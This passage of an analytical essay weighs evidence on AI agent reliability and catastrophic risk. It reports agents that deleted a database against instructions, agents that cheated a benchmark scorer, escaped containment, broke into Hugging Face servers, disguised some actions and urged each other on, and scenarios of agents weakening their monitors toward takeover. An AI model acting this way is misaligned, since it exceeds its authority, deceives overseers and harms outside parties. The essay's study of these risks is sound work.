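On METR's curve, an agent is less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model implies, but more likely to succeed at very long ones. On a task of 160 hours, or four working weeks, its chance of success is one in a thousand under Ord's constant failure rate and one in eleven under METR's curve with β = 1. This difference matters to anyone who counts on errors to stop a long, harmful plan, but we can't tell from the data which model is right. METR also says that it had too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates as high as 95 per cent, so the top row is an extrapolation too.

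Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao replies that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same curve.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. If the failure rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task of the same difficulty once. If two one-hour successes are more likely, the second hour of a long task must be riskier than the first. Zhao found this pattern for the five most advanced models in METR's first data release, which suggests that risk rises during a task. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion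 times. Zhao also warns that the pattern could arise because human time is a loose measure of difficulty. It is therefore unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

### When trying again is cheap

A low success rate doesn't stop someone who can keep trying. A 10 per cent chance of success per try becomes a 96 per cent chance of at least one success over 30 independent tries. According to the table above, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 10 per cent chance of completing tasks that would take a person between 53 and 249 hours, which is more than a working week.

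Real tries are not independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's repeated runs, which found that a model's runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. Suppose that an agent's tries at breaking in succeed 46 per cent of the time on one target in five and only 1 per cent of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is still 10 per cent, but after 30 tries at each target it will have broken into only 41 per cent of them.

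A CyberGym test result that Carlini cites shows the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 66 per cent of the flaws in thirty tries. If it had had only a 13 per cent chance of finding each flaw on each try, matching the best earlier model's score, thirty independent tries would have found over 98 per cent of them. Instead, it missed roughly a third of the flaws however often it tried.

That protects a particular company better than it protects companies in general, because a criminal who wants money can usually move on to another victim. If an attack always works against one company in ten and never works against the other nine, repeating it against one of the nine achieves nothing, but a criminal who tries it on 30 companies at random has a 96 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

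Retries are useful only if the attacker can recognise success, which is easy with a break-in, and can afford to fail. Whether failure is affordable depends on the defenders. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failed try has a probability *d* of getting the attacker caught and stopped. The chance of succeeding before being stopped is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*).

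If each attempt has a *p* = 10 per cent chance of success and each failure has a 1 per cent chance of getting the attacker caught, an attacker who keeps trying succeeds 92 per cent of the time. If defenders catch half of the failures, that drops to 18 per cent. Errors therefore give much more protection when somebody is watching for them.

An agent may also be able to retry single steps. If it gets each of 20 steps right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole plan only 12 per cent of the time. If it can check every step and repeat a failed one up to twice, and the tries are independent, it completes the plan 98 per cent of the time. Retrying works for code that the agent can test and rewrite, but not for a step it can't undo, such as sending a threatening email to the wrong person.

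### Deleted databases and normal accidents

An agent's errors do the most damage in steps that it can't undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database in 2025, despite instructions not to. It also cites OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, for buying something without waiting for the user to confirm.

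An instruction not to delete anything is only more text for the model to continue from, so it makes a deletion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rewording such instructions in tests to see whether the agent still follows them. It would be safer still to give the agent an account that can't delete the database, because the database software would then reject any delete command the model writes.

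A permission like this prevents a failure that somebody has foreseen. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some technologies will have serious accidents that nobody foresaw, even if their managers make no mistakes. He called these normal accidents because they follow from how the system works, not because they happen often. In his theory, the risk is highest when a system's parts interact in ways that operators can't easily see or understand, and one part quickly affects the next, leaving little time to step in. He was writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed.

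Systems built around language models can have both properties. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a hypothetical employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model then writes a crisis response. An ordinary bad day becomes a high-priority case with a formal report. Each component does roughly what its makers intended, but nobody sees the whole chain because different companies run the components. Tests of the language model alone would not reveal the problem.

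*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) applies Perrow's theory to the Hugging Face break-in and compares it with the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He only wanted to measure the size of the network, but the program had a bug and spread much faster than he expected. Within hours it had overloaded some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

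The worm is a better example of an error causing large-scale harm than the break-in. Morris's program did most of its damage because of a mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents needed considerable skill to get into Hugging Face's servers. The worm also shows that the size of an accident can depend less on how serious the error is than on how far the program can spread before somebody stops it.

The Foundation's essay concludes that people should expect and even welcome accidents like these, because they reveal weaknesses while the damage is still limited. The Morris worm led to the first computer emergency response team, although the team began with four part-time workers and a wider network of such teams took most of two decades to form. Perrow instead suggested that society might redesign or abandon some technologies. The essay's argument is reasonable for accidents that people can survive and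 understand, but it gives no reason to think that a small accident will come before a large one.

### Scattered failures or steady ones

The Replit deletion looks like an accident. A model that steadily pursued a goal nobody had given it would be a different problem. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* which kind of failure to expect as models become more capable and take on harder tasks. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, and others belonged to its fellowship programme.

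They ran models on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error can be split into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. If the right answer is A, a model that always answers C fails through bias, while one whose answers jump between all four options fails largely through variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when every failure is the same, to 1, when the failures have no pattern.

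The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included exam questions, software repairs and questions meant to reveal risky attitudes. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning is less consistent. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent, though about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion. Even on the same question, a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the extra length may be a result of the inconsistency rather than its cause.

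The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, but that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

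Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. This would be good news for people who fear a planned takeover, but critics on the forum LessWrong have raised serious objections. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that larger models were more coherent in most of the settings, although the paper's abstract emphasises those where they were less coherent.

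RobertM also objects to the measure, by which a rock would be extremely coherent. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't show how large the error is. Suppose an older model has 20 units of error from bias and 20 from variance, while a newer one has 2 from bias and 8 from variance. Incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but the newer model is more consistent by any ordinary standard, since its variance has fallen from 20 to 8. This also explains how agents could be getting less coherent by this measure while their time horizons grow, which a commenter had asked about.

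*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies. A more important limitation for catastrophic risk is that the tasks gave the models hardly any opportunity to pursue a wrong goal. A model that always picks the same wrong answer in a chemistry exam has a bias but isn't pursuing anything, and a model that was hiding its aims could answer the exam normally. Hägele and colleagues say they measured tasks where the training target and the intended target were about the same. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve. Breakthrough Journal describes this kind of case when it blames the Hugging Face break-in on training that rewarded undetected cheating.

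Variance is also easier to remove than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. For the newer model in the example, averaging eight answers would reduce the variance from 8 to 1 and leave the bias at 2, so most of the remaining error would be consistent. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't average over attempts, because it can't reset the world between them. It could still average several plans before acting.

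The experiments are good evidence that when a current model fails after a long attempt, its next attempt will often fail differently, but weak evidence about whether a more capable model would pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

### Accurate but unreliable

Rabanser and colleagues, who include Kapoor and Narayanan of *AI Snake Oil*, argue that an agent's average success rate leaves out much of what a user needs to know. Two agents may both succeed 80 per cent of the time, but if one always fails on the same fifth of tasks, its user can learn to avoid those tasks. If the other fails at random, its user can't rely on it for anything.

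The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks that involved web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer service tasks for an airline. Every agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

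They define an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. They average this over all tasks and combine it with other measures into a reliability score between 0 and 1.

In the final results of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, success rates ranged from 16.7 to 80 per cent, reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87 and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. The agents mostly handled broken tools well, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could still make some of them fail. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the browsing tasks they were not noticeably better at telling which tasks they had failed, so a user would not know which results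 to check.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability did lag behind, but by less than it appears from the raw scores. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the success rate rose from 17 to 80 per cent, while reliability rose only from 0.69 to 0.85. But the failure rate fell by about three quarters, and the distance from a perfect reliability score fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

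The study has other weaknesses, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It used only two sets of tasks and ran each agent in only one harness per set. An early version of the consistency formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, and some agents could find the answers to the browsing tasks in a file or online. The team corrected both problems before final publication, and the overall trend remained.

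A language model also judged whether the agents had broken rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. The five most accurate agents each broke a rule in 1 to 6 per cent of tasks, and the least accurate agent did so in 33 per cent. This harm shrank as ability grew, as one would expect of harm from failure. Severe violations were rare, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1 per cent.

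Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a post about the research, that unsupervised use in high-stakes settings would require success rates of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. Some people expect agents to become that reliable once they are accurate enough, but the three doubt that agents based on language models are on course for it. In Ord's model, each additional nine in the required success rate makes the time horizon about ten times shorter. At METR's original doubling time of about seven months, making up for that would take roughly two years. At METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, it would take about ten months. Both figures assume that reliability follows Ord's model at success rates that METR can't yet measure.

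### The same mistake everywhere

The difference between scattered and consistent errors matters even more when many organisations use the same model. Copies that share a bias all fail when the same situation arises, whereas random failures are spread over different places and days.

In a hypothetical power grid, AI agents run 100 sites, one agent per site, and the grid can cope with losing any five. In a heatwave, each agent has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly shutting its site down. If the errors are independent, the grid loses six or more sites in about one heatwave in 1,900. If every site uses the same model and the error depends only on the weather, all 100 sites shut down together in one heatwave in 100. The average number of sites lost per heatwave is one in both cases, so testing a single agent would not reveal the difference.

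Using models from several companies should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Hägele and colleagues cite research by Kim, Goel and others suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. This similarity would also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. A checker that misses a random tenth of errors reduces them tenfold, but one that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks approves nearly all of them.

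Replacing many separate systems with one good model can reduce the number of accidents while making the worst accident more likely. Companies have little reason to avoid this, since each is better off with the most accurate model.

### What a catastrophic error would need

None of the errors described here came close to a catastrophe. To kill many people, an agent would need control over weapons or something that many lives depend on, such as a power grid or water supply. The damage would also have to happen before anyone could stop it and be hard to reverse, unlike the deletion of a database that a company has backed up.

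Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents whose work a person approves from agents whose output takes effect directly. Current coding assistants are widely used despite their errors, largely because programmers review the code. A catastrophic accident would almost certainly involve an agent whose output takes effect directly, or a person who approves everything without looking.

More capable models should make fewer errors per action, but the total number of errors can still rise. If the error rate halves in a year while agents take five times as many actions, there will be two and a half times as many errors. At a success rate of 99.999 per cent, a million actions a day produce ten failures a day. Carlini thinks accidents have been limited so far partly because most of the economy does not yet use language models, and he expects accidents to become more common.

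The most dangerous period may be one in which agents are good but not excellent. Nobody would let an agent that fails one time in five run a power station. But if an agent failed once in 10,000 times, an operator might see it work perfectly for years, dismiss the staff who could take over, and then discover a situation it can't handle. Aviation regulators set a target in advance, of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, rather than relying on this kind of experience. AI agents have no comparable target, and their tasks vary so much that one would be hard to define.

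At present, errors probably do more to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, because long plans still fail often and agents control few systems that could kill many people. But harmful plans are becoming more likely to succeed as agents handle longer tasks and can easily retry after a failure, and companies will give agents more control as they come to trust them. Whether accidents become more dangerous depends less on the models than on decisions people can make now, such as which systems an agent may operate, whether it may take irreversible steps, and whether neighboring systems run on the same model.

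## What dangerous things have language models done or helped people do so far?

No language model has caused a catastrophe so far, and much of the evidence about whether one could do so comes from tests. Researchers have tested whether chatbots help beginners with the laboratory skills behind biological weapons, and whether agents can take over a computer network. In real cases, criminals and spies have used models to attack people, and agents have broken into companies although nobody had asked them to.

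### Beginners in a laboratory

Language models now beat experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, and the same knowledge could help someone make a dangerous virus. The risk depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already had. Even a knowledgeable model gives no uplift if a search engine would have helped as much, or if the person still can't do the lab work.

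In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models helped novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people in Massachusetts, mostly students with hardly any laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but not language models. The companies' safety filters were off, so the models were less likely to refuse than the versions the public uses.

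The researchers had decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). These results show no uplift, but nine successes are too few to tell whether the models helped or hindered. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6, from about seven beginners in a hundred to 17.

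Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5 per cent probability that access helps at all. People with language models also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. On one task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

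The models' errors seem to have limited how much they helped. On one of the harder tasks, they often recommended the wrong materials, and the beginners could not tell. Beginners with models placed their first orders sooner than those without, but were no more likely to have chosen the right materials. Bean and colleagues similarly found that people who asked chatbots about imaginary symptoms failed to pick out the good suggestions. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with language models lost some confidence in them, while people without them became more confident that models would have helped.

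All this falls far short of making a biological weapon. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they worked on separate, partly simplified steps. None had to buy anything suspicious, combine the steps into one project or spread a disease.

The trial also leaves out people with biology degrees, who may matter most. They can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a model might help them more than it helps beginners. Because one success is enough to produce a weapon, even a small increase in the number of people who could make one would be serious. If language models raised that number from ten to fourteen worldwide, no trial with 153 beginners would detect it.

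The trial also used models that are now old. Most participants' sessions took place before GPT-5 came out, and the companies have since replaced all the models used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the best experiment on beginners is more than a year out of date.

For newer models, the public mostly knows only what developers choose to disclose. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. In one case, someone wanted help with a research proposal for making the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, progressively more harmful. Anthropic pointed out that such work could also lead to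 vaccines. A blocked request doesn't show that the person meant harm, or that Claude's answer would have given them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

### A network with nobody guarding it

The evidence on computer attacks is stronger, because an agent can carry out the whole attack itself and researchers can watch it do so. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network for this purpose, called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, and AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through. On average it completed 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents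 a network that controls industrial equipment. The table adds the results that AISI published in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Takeovers of the company network | Takeovers of the industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

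With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere between about 11 and 60 per cent, so the difference between three and six successes may be luck. The change from no takeovers to several is less likely to be luck, especially as it fits AISI's results on shorter tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the hardest class of those tasks, which no model could do before April 2025.

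A real company is a harder target than these simulations. In the simulations, the agent starts with access to the network, which an outside attacker would first have to get. There is no defensive software, nobody is watching for intruders, and the agent isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. To illustrate with invented numbers, if defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, the agent would have a 19 per cent chance (0.95³²) of getting through unnoticed, and a success rate of 60 per cent would fall to about 12 per cent. If they had a 10 per cent chance at each step, it would fall to about 2 per cent. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview, once inside, can attack small, weakly defended networks, which many organisations have.

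AISI also measures time horizons on its shorter cyber tasks, at a success rate of 80 per cent. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so AISI can no longer tell what their limit is.

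Developers can restrict who uses a model that runs on their own computers, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than in 2025. If the gap stayed the same, anyone could download a model with the cyber skills of the April version of Mythos Preview by about November 2026. AISI cautions against treating its comparison as a forecast of this, since Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

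Attackers already use language models on real targets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. By the company's account, Claude carried out most of the campaign with little human direction, but its hallucinations hindered the attackers because it sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. Gulf News reports that Anthropic has since blocked further attempts at cyberattacks and surveillance. Carlini described malware that uses a model to search a victim's files for blackmail material.

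These are familiar crimes, done faster or with fewer people, and none comes close to a catastrophe. But the public record is limited, because it consists largely of what companies noticed on their own services and chose to publish. It can't include much of what people do with models they have downloaded. Nothing in the record is close in scale to Amodei's forecast that agents could soon take over the internet. Some experts told Gulf News that the idea is far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented.

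### What OpenAI's agents did in July

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit one particular weakness in a piece of software inside a closed environment and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Its instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Without permission, they set up the message board, reached the internet and took over parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*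 reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and read 956 passwords and other secrets stored at OpenAI.

According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program scoring the test worked, so that they could fool it. They had little need to steal the answers, because METR found that within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. But they believed the scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions, though its account also describes their preoccupation with the scoring. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted money or revenge, or had anything against Hugging Face.

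The agents were also wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how an agent had obtained the code, so the attack gained them nothing. This mistake led them to break into Hugging Face, and they were just as dangerous to the company as if they had been right.

Several agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. One decided to stop, then read a message from another agent telling it to go ahead within six minutes, treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to prevent the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

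METR's account is the most independent one available, but it has limits. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI without payment. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed. OpenAI set the period under examination and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

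OpenAI looked into the training and found that during one run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of the system and sometimes earned rewards for it, which may have reinforced the habit. This agrees with the explanation in Breakthrough Journal. It also means the behaviour could appear wherever a developer rewards results without checking how an agent got them.

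### Three readings of the same break-in

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, sees the break-in as a warning that people could lose control of AI systems. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately had divided up long projects among themselves, and some had risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Cotra had expected to find only a few agents looking for answer keys. She thinks the break-in was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full takeover by AI.

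She predicts that by about the end of February 2027, agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She then describes, without dates, how a takeover might follow. The agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them, and the company would unknowingly build more capable models that joined them. The company would hand over more and more of its work to those models, and governments and armies would come to depend on them too. She also fears that later agents will hide their actions better, so there may be no other warning this clear.

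All five steps in this sequence have to happen. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. The true figure could be much higher, because the steps aren't independent and agents that had already disabled a company's monitoring would find the rest easier. It could also be lower, because people would have months or years to notice. In July the agents made little effort to hide from people. They wrote their plans in their reasoning, and OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

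The Foundation for American Innovation sees the same event as a normal accident, in Perrow's sense, from which society can learn. It expects more such accidents but worries more about criminals or hostile states that deliberately build swarms of agents for attacks and don't disclose how they work. In its view, the damage will depend on whether governments and companies can set up ways to share information and respond before such attacks happen. The essay warns against banning whole categories of experiments in response. It also admits that building trust between incident responders, rather than building technology, took two decades after the Morris worm, and that there isn't time to take that long again.

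This argument depends on people being able to find out what happened. The essay says we should treat accidents as a gift "when they are legible", and the July records were only partly legible. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained actions that agents had disguised. Those it found were small and obvious tests, aimed at the scoring program rather than at human investigators, but it could not rule out having missed some that were better disguised. If agents learn to falsify their records well, people will learn less from each accident, and Cotra's reading will become more plausible.

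The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that AI systems remain under the control of their handlers, who encouraged this behaviour and then stopped paying attention. The columnist quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". The column implies that such incidents will stop if companies take proper care, and that the worst harm will come from people who rely on AI carelessly. In his gravest example, which does not involve rogue agents, he writes that the American military relied on AI at the start of the Iran war to identify a target that was in fact a primary school, and that the bombing killed as many as 180 people. He does not name the system, and it may not have been a language model, but if his account is right, this failure did far more harm than anything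 that happened at Hugging Face.

There is good evidence that OpenAI was careless. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI has also found that its models are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test when they run with the software and instructions of the commercial ChatGPT. However, OpenAI reduced its safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it still relied on a closed environment that it had tested and believed to be secure. The columnist therefore goes too far when he says that OpenAI switched off its safeguards to see what would happen.

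Other organisations besides OpenAI have had this problem. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during tests. AISI, whose job is to test such models safely, disclosed that agents in one of its own routine tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. There is no count of the tests in which nothing went wrong, so we can't calculate how often such incidents happen. They do suggest that taking proper care is harder than the column implies.

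Despite their different tones, these readings can agree that agents did something alarming because people were careless, and that people can learn from it. They differ about what will happen as models improve and companies take more care. If the column is right, incidents should become rare even as agents become more skilled. Cotra would expect them to continue and become harder to see. There is some early evidence for her view: in simulations that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But a simulation tests the model without all the monitoring that a careful company would use, so the result doesn't show that care would fail to prevent incidents.

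### From a break-in to a catastrophe

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems cannot make humanity lose control. To do so, they would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report reached that conclusion before July, when agents showed considerable skill at getting into real systems and some tendency to hide. They didn't show that they could stop people from shutting them down. Many of their runs ended, and the attack on Hugging Face faded when the agents coordinating it were gone.

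In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity and the internet did. They expect this pace because organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around a new technology, and are slowest where mistakes can kill. They argue that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that a more capable system doesn't automatically have more power, because people decide how much it gets.

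Narayanan and Kapoor also give this answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a superintelligent AI told to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. They argue that nobody would put a system in charge of so much before it had proved reliable on smaller jobs, where a system that understood its instructions so badly would fail. For the risks that remain, they recommend precautions that engineers already know: giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, keeping a way to switch it off, and strengthening the defences of likely targets.

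The July break-in doesn't fit this argument well, because the agents took power over Hugging Face's servers without anyone giving it to them. Unlike most abilities, skill at breaking into computers lets a system gain access without anyone having to trust it first. Slow institutions delay the day when an agent runs a power station, but they also delay the response when something goes wrong. OpenAI's staff had signs of trouble for weeks, whereas the agents took about three days from setting up their new message board to running code at Hugging Face.

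Even so, OpenAI has since adopted the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and its own tests suggest that they would have caught the attack. Taking over a server is also much easier than taking over the things that keep people alive. So the break-in is evidence that a system can gain power people didn't give it, but much weaker evidence that ordinary precautions can't contain the danger.

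In 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that advises on national security, asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it for nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate.

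They judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They considered engineered diseases a plausible way to kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, though a secret industrial effort to produce much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. They concluded that none of this could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and keep its secret, and continue working after society had collapsed.

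Vermeer writes that it would be very hard for AI to wipe out humanity, but that it is "not absurd" to say it could. He adds that somebody might build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He nevertheless opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster. The study is often cited, including in the Los Angeles Times column, as showing that AI could not wipe out humanity, which is a stronger claim than Vermeer's own conclusion.

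The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to human survival, objected in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that the RAND team began as sceptics and reached a sceptical result although many leading AI researchers warn of extinction. It also objected that the team argues against a pause. Citing leading researchers isn't a strong argument by itself, since others disagree with them. A better objection is that the study examined methods people already know about, and a system cleverer than its examiners might find another. Defenders of the study reply that critics should then describe one. That is partly fair, but being unable to name a method is weak evidence that none exists.

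A larger problem is that extinction is a very demanding standard. A nuclear war that killed several billion people would be the worst catastrophe in history but would not count as extinction, so the RAND study is no reassurance about catastrophic harm in general. According to Gulf News, the RAND team thought AI could not bring about the use of nuclear weapons "at present" because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. The team added that this could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorized access.

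Vermeer's view hasn't softened since the summer of 2026. In comments quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he calls predictions of extinction "prophecies", because each depends on assumptions about future events that nobody can test. That is a reasonable objection to exact probabilities of extinction, but it applies less well to the four capabilities on his own list, because researchers can test for some of them. In July the agents gained control of computers but not of any physical system that lives depend on. They persuaded other agents, not people, and they ran on computers that OpenAI owned and paid for. An AI would not have to come up with the goal of killing on a large scale by itself, because a person could supply it.

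## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention away from present harm?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI might kill everyone. His former colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Their posts got enormous coverage. Critics replied that such talk does harm too, either by drawing attention and money away from people whom AI is hurting now or by advertising the companies that build it.

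### Diversion and advertising

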